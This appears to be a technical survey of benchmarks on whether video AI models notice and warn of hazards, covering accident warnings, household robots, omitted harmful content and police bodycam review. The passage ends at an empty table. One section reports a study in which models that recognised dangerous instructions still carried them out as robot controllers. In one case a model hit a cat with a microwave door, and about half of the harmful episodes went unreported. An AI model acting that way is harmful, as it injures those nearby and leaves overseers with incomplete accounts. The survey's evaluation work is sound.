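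Few of the questions in any of these tests concern hazards. Moment-Video has no category for road traffic or security cameras. Its closest categories are manual assembly (96 videos) and industrial machinery (25 videos), on which the 34 models scored an average of 16.3% and 13.5%. Many of the assembly questions may have as little to do with safety as the one about plastic caps. A pedestrian stepping off a kerb could be easier to notice than a cap, or harder if far away, so these scores don't measure how often a model in a car or a warehouse monitor would miss a hazard.

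The questions also give the model something specific to look for. "How many plastic caps did the worker remove?" points it to the worker's hands, whereas a monitor usually has a standing instruction to report anything dangerous. The monitor has to notice the forklift near-miss without being asked about a forklift, which is probably harder even when the frames show it clearly.

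## Do models warn of accidents in time?

A warehouse monitor has to decide at every moment whether to raise an alarm. It can miss the danger, warn too late, or warn so often that workers stop listening. *PaSBench-Video* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 general-purpose models for all three failures.

The benchmark has 481 videos that lead up to an accident: 201 of driving, 201 of daily life, 46 of industrial work and 33 of healthcare. The industrial and healthcare videos are AI-generated because the researchers found no suitable dataset. In each video, annotators marked the risk onset, which is the earliest frame with enough visible evidence to justify a warning, and the frame in which the accident begins. The median gap between the two is 3.0 seconds overall and 2.2 seconds in driving. Another 259 videos are ordinary driving, home and surveillance footage, for which a model should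 give no warning.

The researchers fed each video to the models as a stream. At each step, a model received at most the last three seconds of video, along with its own short text summary of earlier windows, and decided whether to warn. It then received a new window ending 0.3 seconds later. A 36-second clip, the average length of the safe-driving videos, required about 120 decisions.

### Four ways to score a warning

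One video shows an infant who starts climbing a crib rail and falls about eight seconds later. Suppose the climb starts at second 10 and the fall at second 18. The main results require a lead time (the time between a warning and the accident) of at least one second, so a warning has to come by second 17. The four measures get stricter step by step:

1. Some warning comes by second 17. Even a warning at second 3, before the infant starts climbing, is enough.
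2. Some warning comes between seconds 10 and 17, whatever the model did earlier.
3. The first warning in the video comes between seconds 10 and 17.
4. The first warning comes in that interval and also names the right danger. "The child may choke on a toy" would fail.

For six of the models, this table shows the percentage of accident videos in which each model met each condition and the percentage of safe videos in which it gave at least one false warning. Some totals are calculated from the published results for each type of video.

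| Model | Some warning in time | Some warning between onset and deadline | First warning well timed | First warning well timed and right danger | False warning in a safe video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.6 | 81.1 | 30.8 | 20.0 | 82.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.2 | 74.6 | 28.1 | 14.3 | 46.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.9 | 62.2 | 21.6 | 12.7 | 71.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.1 | 34.9 | 18.9 | 11.9 | 30.5 |
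| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.7 | 33.5 | 18.7 | 14.3 | 27.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.0 | 15.8 | 10.8 | 3.1 | 12.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 13 models on the strictest measure, at 20.0%. Its 93.6% on the loosest measure means little because it also warned in 82.6% of the videos where nothing was wrong.

Across the models, the strictest measure and the rate of false warnings have a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Zhao and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they conclude that the models differ mainly in how readily they raise an alarm, and that more sensitive models produce more warnings but not better-placed ones. The correlation accounts for only about 41% of the variation, and Gemini 3 Flash matched Claude Opus 4.7 on the strictest measure with far fewer false warnings. The more sensitive models in the table also placed more first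 warnings correctly, but this improvement was small compared with the increase in warnings. From Claude Haiku 4.5 to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share of accidents with some warning rises by 77 percentage points, while the share with a well-timed first warning rises by only 20.

Models often named the wrong danger even when their first warning was well timed. In 37% of 504 such errors, they named the wrong object of the right kind, such as a turquoise bus instead of the brown car that was pulling out. In another 34%, they named a different kind of thing, such as a pedestrian when the danger was a car running a red light, which a driver looking for a pedestrian may notice too late.

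### Why driving is harder than home monitoring

Claude Opus 4.7 did much better on home and surveillance videos than on driving videos. Among sources that supplied both risky and safe videos, its first warning was well timed in 56.2% of home and surveillance videos but only 6.2% of driving videos. It gave false warnings in 22.7% of the safe home and surveillance videos and 81.9% of the safe driving videos. It warned an average of 38.9 times per safe driving clip, or in about one of every three decisions.

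The researchers suggest that the models react to visible activity rather than predict whether it will cause harm. A person climbing through a window at night looks unusual from the start, but a car merging safely looks much like one about to cause a crash. Claude Opus 4.7 gave its first warning before the marked risk onset in 72% of the risky driving videos, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 90%. Some of these early warnings may have been reasonable, because annotators chose the later time when the first sign was ambiguous.

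The driving videos also leave much less time for a correct warning. The median gap between onset and accident is 11.9 seconds in the main set of home videos and 2.5 seconds in the driving videos used for this comparison. Because a warning must come at least one second before the accident, a model has about 11 seconds to warn in the median home video and 1.5 seconds in the median driving video. A model that warned at random moments would therefore score better on the home videos. The shorter window doesn't explain the false warnings in safe videos, though, so models probably do have trouble telling ordinary traffic from danger.

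### Did the models get enough frames?

PaSBench-Video sampled 10 frames per second, so each window held up to 31 frames. The shortest gap between risk onset and accident is 1.3 seconds, or about 13 frames, so dangers that fall between sampled frames can explain few of the failures. Moment-Video similarly found that many errors remain when the frames contain the evidence.

The frames may still have lost detail, because the researchers arranged them in contact sheets (grids of pictures within one image), where each picture may get fewer visual tokens than a separate frame would. The results show that dense sampling isn't enough to produce good warnings. The researchers tested no other frame rate, so the results don't show how much worse the same models would do at 1 FPS.

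*RiskCueBench* (Luo, Prabhu and colleagues, 2026) sampled video at 1 FPS. Its 986 clips show car traffic and protests, and about half lead to a crash or violence. These risky clips show only the early signs and stop before the incident. The model has to predict whether something dangerous will happen.

The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, had an F1 score of 0.69 on car crashes and 0.67 on protests, while people scored 0.98 and 0.97. Random guessing would score 0.50 and 0.44. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of risky clips a model catches with the share of its alarms that are right.

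Sampling could account for part of that gap. The risky crash clips last 1.4 seconds on average according to the paper's table, although its text gives 2.4 seconds. At 1 FPS, a model gets one or two frames from a 1.4-second clip, while a person watching it at 30 FPS would see about 40. Without a test at a higher rate, we can't tell how much the extra frames would help.

Clip length could also have helped both people and models identify the risky clips. The normal driving clips average 3.5 seconds, so length alone would separate most of them from the risky ones.

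Luo and colleagues also shuffled the frames, reversed them, and swapped the two halves of each clip. None of these changes moved the average score by more than 0.02, and the researchers concluded that the models don't reason about the order of events. This test shows little for risky crash clips, because a model with a single frame has nothing to reorder. The protest clips provide better evidence, because even the risky ones last six seconds on average. Changing the order made hardly any difference for the protest clips either.

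The researchers examined 120 of Gemini's wrong answers about car crashes and found reasoning errors in 92.5% and perceptual errors, such as overlooking a vehicle that entered the road, in 38.3%. Many had both. Frame sampling may have caused some of the perceptual errors, because the overlooked vehicles may never have appeared clearly in a sampled frame.

### Household robots and the last moment to act

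*HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can detect a household robot's dangerous actions, such as driving into a chair or putting metal in a microwave. Its 438 videos were made with a video generator and a physics simulator. Annotators marked when the action first heads towards danger, when harm becomes very likely, and when the impact happens. The deadline for a useful intervention is 0.2 seconds before harm becomes very likely. A warning after the impact counts as a miss.

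In the main test, models received two-second windows at 10 FPS, with the time printed on every frame. The table shows when the models gave warnings, as a percentage of all videos. HD-Guard, the researchers' own system, combines a small, fast model with a larger, slower one.

| System | Too early | Before the deadline | After the deadline, before impact | Missed, or after impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
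| GPT-5.1 | 37.9 | 13.9 | 19.0 | 29.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 66.9 | 14.8 | 8.7 | 9.6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 53.9 | 22.2 | 15.3 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 10.7 | 7.3 | 26.5 | 55.5 |
| HD-Guard | 24.9 | 15.1 | 27.6 | 32.2 |

InternVL3.5-8B gave the most warnings before the deadline, but more than half of its warnings came too early. Qwen3-VL-4B rarely warned too early but missed more than half of the dangers. The boundary between "too early" and "in time" is imprecise, however, because annotators differed by an average of 1.1 seconds on when an action first headed towards danger, before the researchers settled these disagreements.

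HomeSafe-Bench has no safe videos, so it can't measure how often a robot would stop for no reason during a normal day. Older work often has the same gap, which *PaSBench-Video* addresses. *Progressive Risk Estimation for Accident Anticipation* (2026) notes that standard scores for accident prediction can also leave out false alarms during normal driving.

In Google DeepMind's ASIMOV-2.0, models must identify the last moment at which someone could still have prevented an injury. For *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) generated 287 short videos from real hospital injury reports. Of these, 94 show a realistic injury, and the rest show potentially confusing scenes without one. Five people rated each video, and the researchers kept only those for which the raters gave roughly the same time.

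Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were off by 0.75 seconds on average and were within half a second of the human answer in 56% of videos. That is fairly precise, but the model was answering in hindsight. A model that sees someone fall can work backwards to the last chance to catch them, while a live monitor has to recognise that chance before the fall.

The researchers also compared videos with written descriptions of dangerous situations. GPT-5's accuracy in recognising risks was 40 percentage points lower with video, and Claude Opus 4.1's was 27 points lower. The models can evidently recognise many dangers described in text but often miss them in video. Jindal and colleagues don't compare frame rates, so sampling may be responsible for some of the difference. Google has continued this line of work and reports in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that its newer robotics model stops a humanoid robot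 when a person is nearby and restarts it once the area is clear. A person nearby usually stays visible for much longer than a brief near-miss.

### Why looking more often raises false alarms

Suppose a model wrongly warns in 1% of its decisions when nothing is wrong. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n decisions is

P(false alarm) = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

If a model has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm at each decision, deciding once per second over a 36-second clip gives it a 30% chance of at least one false alarm. Deciding every 0.3 seconds, as in PaSBench-Video, raises that chance to 70%. More frequent decisions also improve detection. If the model has a 30% chance of recognising a real danger at each decision, and the danger stays visible for three seconds, its chance of catching the danger rises from 66% with three decisions to 97% with ten.

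Frequent decisions also make the first warning more likely to be false. If the danger appears 18 seconds into the video, the model has already made about 60 decisions and has a 45% chance of having raised a false alarm. In practice, neighbouring windows share most of their frames, so their errors tend to occur together and the chance of a false alarm grows more slowly. But dangers are much rarer in a real warehouse than in a benchmark. During an eight-hour shift with one decision per second, a 1% error rate would produce 288 false alarms, probably alongside few or no real near-misses.

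*InteractionBench* (2026) tests video assistants that should speak only when something relevant happens. Qwen3-VL-8B, asked repeatedly during the video, scored 77.8 for timing but only 10.9 for staying silent when it should. Across the tested systems, better timing came with worse scores for staying silent.

Adding frames without adding decisions is less risky, but it still gives a harmless movement more chances to look dangerous. Pu and colleagues tested this with HD-Guard, which samples at 1 FPS until its small model flags possible danger and can then sample faster. They set the rate after a flag to 1, 2, 5 and 10 FPS. The overall safety score, out of 100, rose from 23.46 at 1 FPS to 25.00 at 5 FPS, then fell to 24.88 at 10 FPS, where there were slightly more false triggers.

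The recommended rate is 5 FPS, but the differences between rates are small. The share of videos with a warning before the deadline rose from 13.7% at 1 FPS to 16.2% at 10 FPS, a gain of 11 videos out of 438. The test also can't measure the benefit of sampling faster before the small model flags a possible danger, when a brief danger is most likely to be missed.

A system can reduce false alarms by waiting for confirmation. The driver-warning system in *Observe Before You Alert* (Wang, Li and Zhou, 2026) can stay silent, alert the driver, or observe for longer. It always uses eight frames, but spreads them over a long period when the road looks safe and packs them closely together once it has raised an alert. The long windows provide context that reduces false alarms, and the short ones capture fast movements.

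The system raised an alert in 88.4% of the dangerous videos, but only 18.8% of the moments it flagged warranted one. That is barely more than the 18.4% for the best existing system in the comparison. Observing for longer also uses up time the driver may need.

### When a correct warning comes too late

An accurate warning is useless if it comes too late to act on. In one of PaSBench-Video's driving clips, a vehicle ahead starts braking and a cyclist is struck 1.5 seconds later. If the driver needs at least one second to respond, the model has at most half a second to warn them. It makes a decision every 0.3 seconds, so it gets one or two chances.

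Many warnings in driving videos came less than one second before the accident. When a first warning counted at any time between risk onset and the accident, the 13 models timed it correctly in an average of 24.7% of driving videos. When it had to come at least one second before the accident, the average fell to 10.1%. In daily-life videos, which usually leave more time to warn, the same requirement lowered the average only from 30.3% to 24.3%.

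Across all first warnings that came between onset and accident, the median lead time was 1.7 seconds. A car at 50 km/h covers about 24 metres in that time and needs roughly 17 metres to stop. An automatic system could therefore avoid a stationary obstacle if the warning reached it without delay, but half a second of processing would use up the margin of about 7 metres.

PaSBench-Video doesn't count processing time, because the video effectively pauses while the model answers. Even the fastest model took a median of 3.5 seconds per decision, so a typical warning that passed the timing test would have arrived after the accident.

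HD-Guard took an average of 3.1 seconds to answer, compared with 6.25 for Qwen3-Omni, a larger single model. Pu and colleagues argue that HD-Guard's tendency to flag dangers early, by 2.4 seconds on average, helps compensate for the delay, though the system would still be about 0.7 seconds behind. Slow models also make false alarms harder to avoid, because a system that needs three seconds to answer has to base its warning on evidence from three seconds earlier, when a dangerous action may still look harmless.

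### What newer models do

*From Perception to Prediction and Intervention* (Cui, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models as live assistants on tasks that include warning of collisions in dashcam videos. General-purpose models received one frame per second and decided every second whether to speak. They tended to respond too often or repeat themselves, while models built for live video often missed events or responded late. GPT-5.6 Luna did best overall, with an average score of only 46.6 out of 100.

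That score penalizes delay only lightly. It multiplies the value of a correct answer by e^(−0.05t), where t is the number of seconds between the answer and the ideal moment, and divides the result by the number of answers given for the same event. A warning two seconds late keeps 90% of its value, while one given three times loses at least two thirds. Two seconds hardly matter for a cooking assistant, but in the driving videos that Zhao and colleagues took from the same dashcam collection, the median gap between risk onset and accident was about 2.5 seconds, so a two-second delay would leave almost no time to brake.

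*Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, as controllers of a simulated household robot. The dangers are visible from the start, so the models don't have to catch a brief event. Ten of the twelve models judged more than 87% of the dangerous instructions to be risky when asked directly, but only two refused in more than 70% of cases when controlling the robot.

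In one scene, GPT-6 Astra recognised that closing a microwave would be risky with a cat in the door's path. When it controlled the robot, it planned to avoid the cat but still hit it with the door. In about half of the episodes that ended in harm, the models never mentioned the danger or its victim.

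## What do models leave out when they review recorded footage?

A safety officer who reads a model's summary of warehouse video can check the events it mentions, but if it leaves out a forklift near-miss, the officer has no reason to look for one. Researchers measure this problem with the omission rate, the share of videos containing harmful content in which the model fails to report that content.

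### Harmful clips in ordinary videos

In *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models*, Cao and colleagues added violent, criminal or pornographic material to 200 ordinary videos. It appeared as a four-second clip replacing part of the video, a small inset in the corner of every frame, or a transparent overlay across every frame. The researchers then asked five open models from 2024 whether the video contained violence, crime or pornography, and counted each "no" as an omission.

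The table shows omission rates averaged over the three kinds of material. The second column gives the sampling settings the paper lists for each model family, which may differ from those used in the test.

| Model | Frames sampled | Four-second clip | Corner inset | Overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 1 FPS | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 4 to 64 | 100% | 71% | 100% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-32B | 4 to 64 | 93% | 79% | 76% |
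| VideoLLaMA 2 | 8 or 16 | 97% | 99% | 93% |
| ShareGPT4Video | 16, chosen by content | 98% | 98% | 95% |

### How much can sampling explain?

The paper's example videos last about 1.5 to 2.5 minutes. In a two-minute video, 16 evenly spaced frames should miss a four-second clip about half the time. VideoLLaMA 2 failed to report the clip 97% of the time. If it used 16 frames, it received a frame from the clip in about 50 of every 100 videos and answered "yes" for three. If it used 8 frames, sampling would have missed the clip in about 73 videos, and the model would still have failed to report it in 24 of the other 27.

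LLaVA-Video's result is even harder to explain by sampling. At the listed rate of 1 FPS, about four frames from each video would show the clip, yet the model missed 95% of the clips.

ShareGPT4Video picks frames by their content, but it did no better on brief clips than systems that space frames evenly. Cao and colleagues conclude that the small number of frames matters more than how a system chooses them. But ShareGPT4Video also missed 95% of the overlays, which appeared in every frame, so its failure on brief clips is weak evidence about the effect of either the number of frames or how they are chosen.

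Missed frames can't explain the failures on insets and overlays, because every frame a model samples contains them. Small insets can still lose detail when the system averages neighbouring tokens. Overlays cover the whole picture, so averaging should affect them less, but the models still missed 76 to 100% of them. However, an overlay mixes two scenes in one image, so it may be harder to make out than the same clip shown normally. The researchers describe all the added material as clearly visible to people but report no test with human viewers.

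### Do the models recognise the clips at all?

A high omission rate could also mean that a model can't recognise violence or crime. The researchers didn't check this directly by showing each model the harmful clips alone. The closest substitute is a test on 50 videos in which they enlarged the inset in steps until it filled the frame. Once the inset covered a quarter of the picture, LLaVA-Video's omission rate fell below 20% for all three kinds of material, although the rate for crime fluctuated at larger sizes.

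LLaVA-Video can therefore recognise most of this material when it fills a large part of the screen for the whole video, but does not report it when it lasts four seconds out of two minutes, or about 3% of the frames. This may be because a few unusual frames have too little influence on an answer about the whole video. Keeping the clip at full size and varying only its length would test this explanation.

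The researchers ran this test only on LLaVA-Video. LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B reported 59% of the pornographic insets, so it can evidently recognise some of that material. VideoLLaMA 2 and ShareGPT4Video answered "no" for at least 84% of videos, whatever the material and however it was added, and moderately larger insets made almost no difference. The published results don't show whether those two models overlooked the material or couldn't recognise it.

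Another experiment compared how well LLaVA-Video and its visual encoder, SigLIP, on its own could tell harmful videos from harmless ones, using 100 of each for every kind of material. Both did well on the harmless videos, but the full model did much worse than the encoder on the harmful ones.

The encoder and the full model received the same frames, so sampling can't explain this gap. The evidence was in the encoder's output, but the full model's answer didn't reflect it. Cao and colleagues attribute the loss to the language model, which they argue gives too much weight to text and too little to images. They may be right, but LLaVA-Video also pools its tokens after the encoder, so some of the evidence may have been lost before it reached the language model.

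### A habit of answering "no"

A model that answered "no" to every question would have an omission rate of 100% but would classify every harmless video correctly. To check for this bias toward "no", a test has to compare how often the model answers "yes" for harmful videos and for harmless ones. If the rate is 5% for both, the model's answers don't distinguish harmful videos from harmless ones.

LLaVA-Video is the only one of the five models for which the study reports results on harmless videos. It classified most of them correctly, which could mean either that it distinguishes harmful videos from harmless ones or that it tends to answer "no". The results with enlarged insets show that it does answer "yes" when the evidence is overwhelming, so it may just have a high threshold for doing so. If so, a different question or a lower threshold could recover some of the omissions without changing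 the frames. A tendency to answer "no" could explain nearly all of the results for VideoLLaMA 2 and ShareGPT4Video.

A model's answer about footage can depend heavily on how the question is worded. *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"* (2024) examined how models including GPT-4 and Gemini assessed home-surveillance videos. According to Notebookcheck, the models mostly said that no crime had occurred or gave an ambiguous answer, but sometimes recommended calling the police anyway. When the videos did show a crime, Gemini recommended calling the police in about 51% of cases in mostly white neighbourhoods and 65% in majority-minority ones. A "no" when asked whether a crime occurred is therefore weak evidence that a model detected nothing, and its recommendation to call the police may depend on more than the crime.

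Omission rates can also understate how often models miss harmful scenes, because a model may answer "yes" for the wrong reason. When the model answered "yes", Cao and colleagues asked it for the time, location and a description of the harmful scene. The time was wrong in all nine examples they published. For a video lasting 2 minutes 39 seconds, the model placed an assault almost 103 minutes in and described police arresting a man beside a pickup truck. Most of the descriptions were of something harmless in the original video or something that wasn't there.

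The test also named the kind of material to look for, a hint that a summariser wouldn't get. A model that denies seeing violence when asked about it will probably not mention violence in a summary. But the study didn't score free summaries, so its figures are not omission rates for summaries, although its abstract presents the problem that way.

The figures also don't describe current commercial systems, which the researchers left to later work. The researchers excluded larger models because their two graphics cards couldn't run them.

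### Police body cameras

Body-worn cameras record far more than police forces can watch. *From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026) cites figures from a year-long trial in London, in which 814 officers made 48,281 recordings totalling 12,212 hours. This footage shows real events in their original setting, unlike the videos with inserted clips.

In September 2026, Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage* reported that AI models get basic facts wrong in one out of four cases, such as whether an officer handcuffed someone or drew a gun. The underlying study, *EgoPolice* (Gonzalez Saez-Diez, Chung and colleagues, 2026), uses 185 hours of publicly available video from police in California, Illinois, Texas and Washington, DC. Thirty-three students labelled clips lasting one second, ten seconds and one minute by whether an officer ran, handcuffed someone,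 drew a weapon or gave medical help. The researchers tested models on classifying the action and answering multiple-choice questions.

The study tested 12 models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaMA-VID. On one-minute clips, the best models were right about 77% of the time and the worst 11%. The "one in four" figure is therefore roughly the error rate of the best models. It combines different kinds of error, so it doesn't show how often models leave something out. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro had trouble recognising when an officer had a weapon out. The study didn't cover the specialised products that some police departments already use, and the general-purpose models it tested are now more than a year old.

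Olga Russakovsky, who led the research, attributes the problem to the models being trained on staged, clear, well-lit video, whereas real body-camera footage is grainy, blurry and fast-moving. Neither the paper's abstract nor Princeton's article mentions frame sampling as a cause.

Sampling could still contribute to these errors. A model that takes 16 frames from a one-minute clip receives one every 3.75 seconds. If an officer draws a weapon and puts it away within two seconds, there is about a 47% chance that no frame shows the weapon. If the weapon stays out for ten seconds, at least two frames fall within that time, but a shaking camera may blur them. Denser sampling would then help by giving the model more chances at a sharp frame. Running the same models on the same clips at several frame rates would show how many of the errors come from sampling.

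### Newer models on the same frames

Mustafa and Husain tested newer systems on 27 public recordings from British police forces, totalling 118 minutes. The systems had to list 16 types of event, such as handcuffing, a stop and search or the use of a Taser, with their start and end times. The researchers' own system combines a network that describes the frames, a speech model and GPT-5.

F1 scores, given here out of 100, fall when a model misses events or makes wrong reports. An event counts as unsupported if another AI model judged that the recording doesn't back it up. This judge agreed with human reviewers on 96 of 100 sample events.

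| System | F1, all recordings | F1, mostly shouting or crowd noise | Reported events that are unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' system | 63.1 | 49.7 | 13.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.6 | 44.9 | 14.2% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 52.0 | 38.2 | 21.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 49.7 | 37.8 | 29.5% |

The paper doesn't report missed events separately. If Gemini missed events as often as it reported wrong ones, an F1 of 60.6 would mean it missed about 39% of events. Some of these would be events it noticed but labelled or timed wrongly, because a match required the right type and enough overlap in time.

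All four systems received the same frames, so sampling can't explain the 13-point gap between the best and the worst. The results don't show how much any of them would have gained from denser sampling, because the researchers didn't vary the frame rate.

Sound may fill some of the gaps between frames. The researchers' system scored 56.5 without its speech model and 63.1 with it. A soundtrack runs continuously, so a shouted warning can reach the model even if no sampled frame shows what caused it. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sound, because GPT-5 also used the transcript to label the events. All the systems scored lowest on recordings that were mostly shouting or crowd noise, though there were only three of these.

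The test leaves out events shorter than one second because annotators didn't mark them. It may also undercount omissions, because two other AI models produced the first list of events, which people then corrected against the video. Mustafa and Husain acknowledge that this can leave out events the models didn't list. If the tested systems miss the same things as those models, such as a small object changing hands, the omission may never count as an error.

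### Why omissions are harder to check

Each event in Mustafa and Husain's test comes with a start and end time, so a reviewer can check that part of the recording and reject an invented event. When an event is omitted, the reviewer has no timestamp to find it by. Mustafa and Husain recommend that people verify every output that enters a police record. This would catch many invented events but few omitted ones, unless the reviewers also watch the surrounding footage.

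*OmniEye* (Keita, Srbinovska et al., 2026) describes a review system with the same problem. A model processes the video and sound of each 30-second window of a recording and stores a description in a searchable database. When an officer asks a question, an agent searches the descriptions, retrieves the windows that seem relevant, and has the model re-examine them before citing them. This second look can correct a mistaken description. But if the first description of a window left out a knife, a search for "knife" may never retrieve that window.

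Specific questions can also draw out details. Gupta, Alex and colleagues (2026), in *BodyCam-VQA*, note that current models often overlook potential evidence and subtle interactions between suspects and officers. They experiment with models that generate probing questions about a video to improve its description. A question such as "What is the man holding in his left hand?" directs the model to a detail a general summary might skip. But if the question generator works from a description that doesn't mention the man, it is unlikely to ask about his hand.

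## How can one measure what an agent fails to see?

To find out whether a warehouse monitor would catch a forklift near-miss, an operator has to show it near-misses and count how many it reports. A good average score on a general video benchmark is no substitute. *Shot-Aware Frame Sampling for Video Understanding* (Zhao, Fu et al., 2026) compared ways of choosing frames on two tests. Uniform sampling and the paper's own content-based method both led to 67.0% correct answers on Video-MME, a general benchmark. For the other test, the researchers inserted unrelated images into short videos for less than a second. At an average of one frame every two seconds, uniform sampling caught the inserted image in 12.9% of videos and the content-based method caught it in 84.7%. A variant that picked only typical-looking frames caught 1.0% and still scored 67.2% on Video-MME.

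Average scores hide such misses because most benchmark questions are about things that stay visible for a long time or that a model can guess. *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited 115 video benchmarks. On 35 of them, a model could come close to the full-video score without seeing any frames. On the 51 benchmarks tested with altered video, models kept a median of 96% of their accuracy when the frames were shuffled and 78% when they saw only a continuous tenth of the video. Shifting the sampling times left the median score unchanged, so you can tell little from a benchmark average about which events fell between frames.

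In *TempCore*, Ok and Lee (2025) looked for questions that depend on the choice of frames. They gave eight models either the 32 frames that best matched a question and its answer or the 32 that matched worst. Depending on the benchmark, only 5.5 to 31% of the questions were both sensitive to this choice and hard to answer without the video.

### Necessary sampling density

In *Does Your Vision-Language Model Get Lost in the Long Video Sampling Dilemma?*, Qu, Tang and colleagues (2025) introduce LSDBench, a benchmark of questions that should require dense sampling. They define a question's necessary sampling density as the lowest uniform frame rate that provides enough information to answer it, assuming no prior knowledge of the video. For example, in an hour-long first-person recording, one frame per minute is enough to tell which places the camera wearer visited, but working out the order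 in which they bagged the groceries takes about one frame per second.

Identifying the forklift near-miss takes three frames within 0.6 seconds, so the necessary density is 5 FPS. This figure depends on the video and the question, not the model, so a weak model may still fail at that rate.

LSDBench has 1,304 multiple-choice questions about 400 first-person videos, which last 45 minutes on average. GPT-4o captioned every minute of video, grouped the captions into scenes and activities, and wrote questions about segments shorter than five minutes. Each question includes a description that identifies the relevant part of the video. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the answers using the clip and human descriptions of each action. GPT-4o then revised the wrong options to make them harder to rule out from the text alone. Filtering removed almost 90% of the original 11,342 questions.

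The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with the number of frames in brackets.

| Model | No video | Full video | Relevant segment only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29.1 | 56.2 (2,700) | 64.8 (180) |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 30.2 | 52.5 (768) | 56.4 (180) |
| InternVideo2.5 | 36.1 | 50.1 (256) | 59.1 (256) |
| LongVILA | 36.9 | 49.8 (256) | 54.2 (64) |

Gemini ran at 1 FPS both times, so its full-video input included about 180 frames of the relevant segment and some 2,500 others. Its 8.6-point loss therefore comes from the irrelevant frames, which Qu and colleagues describe as noise, rather than from missing evidence.

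The questions may also need fewer frames than their design suggests. Given only the relevant segment, Qwen2.5-VL answered 49.6% correctly with one frame every ten seconds and 56.4% at 1 FPS. If every question required 1 FPS, the score at a tenth of that rate should have been much closer to the 30.2% the model gets without any video. The paper infers the need for a high frame density from how short the actions are. A tester who needs the minimum frame rate for a particular hazard can measure it by showing people the clip at lower and lower frame rates until they can no longer answer.

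### Put the event in before the software samples

An insertion test, which developers often call a "needle in a haystack" test, places a known event at a known time in otherwise ordinary video. It can measure sampling losses only if the event is in the video before the software picks its frames, and many published tests insert it afterward. For example, *Mavors* (2025) samples frames from the video first, then replaces one of them with an image.

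*Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) reports a score of 100% for finding a single inserted frame in videos of up to 30 minutes, sampled at 1 FPS. Sampling a 30 FPS recording at that rate would include a given frame only about 3% of the time, so the test almost certainly ensured that the inserted frame was in the input. *When Does Temporal Grounding Help Video Reasoning?* (2026) uses inserted clips of 3 to 68 seconds, each with at least three frames in the input. Both tests measure whether a model can find evidence it has received, so they don't show how often sampling misses an event.

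For the warehouse monitor, a tester could film a dummy in the forklift's path with the warehouse's own camera, and cut the result into ordinary footage. The clips should vary in at least five ways:

| What varies | Example values | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.6 and 3.2 s | events that fall between frames |
| Height of the person in the original frame | 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 pixels | detail lost in resizing, pooling or pruning |
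| Position | centre, edges, corners | pruning that favours part of the frame |
| Start time | ten steps across one sampling interval | dependence on the sampling clock |
| Length of the surrounding video | 10 s, 2 min, 1 hour | frame caps and distraction by other frames |

Adding surrounding video can lower a model's accuracy even when the frames showing the event remain in its input. In *Caved or Convinced*, Cao and colleagues lengthened their videos so that the input grew from 16 to 24 frames but still included the frames showing the two events. LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy at telling which event came first fell from about 76% to 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Hugging Face's *TimeScope* (2025) tests a much wider range of video lengths by inserting short clips into videos that last from one minute to eight hours.

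Everything else should vary at random, so that the results don't depend on one background or jacket colour. Baskar and colleagues changed the colours, shapes, paths and start delays in their animations while keeping the schedule of events the same. The event also mustn't leave a lasting trace that reveals the answer, a condition Liu and colleagues set for Moment-Video.

The test also needs videos with no dangerous event. Some should be long stretches of ordinary footage. Others should contain a harmless event, such as a worker crossing an empty lane, spliced in exactly as the near-misses are. If the agent also raises the alarm for the spliced harmless events, it may be reacting to the edit.

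### Log what reached the model

A model's answers alone don't show what it saw. In Zhao and colleagues' insertion test with uniform sampling, the model correctly identified the inserted object in 30.8% of videos, but the object appeared in its input for only 12.9%. The model must therefore have guessed correctly in at least 17.9% of videos.

For every run, the tester should save the times of the sampled frames, their size after resizing and the number of tokens per frame. If the software prunes tokens, the tester should also record which ones it kept.

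People then judge whether the input was sufficient. They should see the frames at the size the model received, mixed with frames from clean videos, and answer the same question as the model without knowing whether an event occurred. The reviewers in the Moment-Video audit, by contrast, knew the correct answers.

Correct answers also need checking. Cao and colleagues replaced the frames that showed the two events with background, and the accuracy of the models that could tell the order of the events dropped to chance. Replacing the same number of other frames made little difference, which shows that the models had relied on the event frames.

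Services that sample video internally may not disclose which frames they used. A tester can estimate the number of frames from the token count. At 70 tokens per frame, for example, 8,400 visual tokens correspond to roughly 120 frames. To estimate when those frames occurred, the tester can upload a video in which every frame shows its own number in large type and ask the model to list the numbers. This depends on the model reading them correctly, and the service may sample another video differently. Extracting the frames and sending them as separate images gives an exact record of what the model received, but the model may handle separate images worse than a video file.

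### Find out where each event was lost

Suppose the monitor samples a frame on every full second and must report anyone in the forklift lane within three seconds after they enter. One clear frame is enough. In each trial below, a person stays in the lane for 0.6 seconds.

| Trial | Person in lane | Frame taken in that time | Reviewers see the person in the frame as sent | Model's answer | Same frame, full size and no pruning | Point of loss |
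|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
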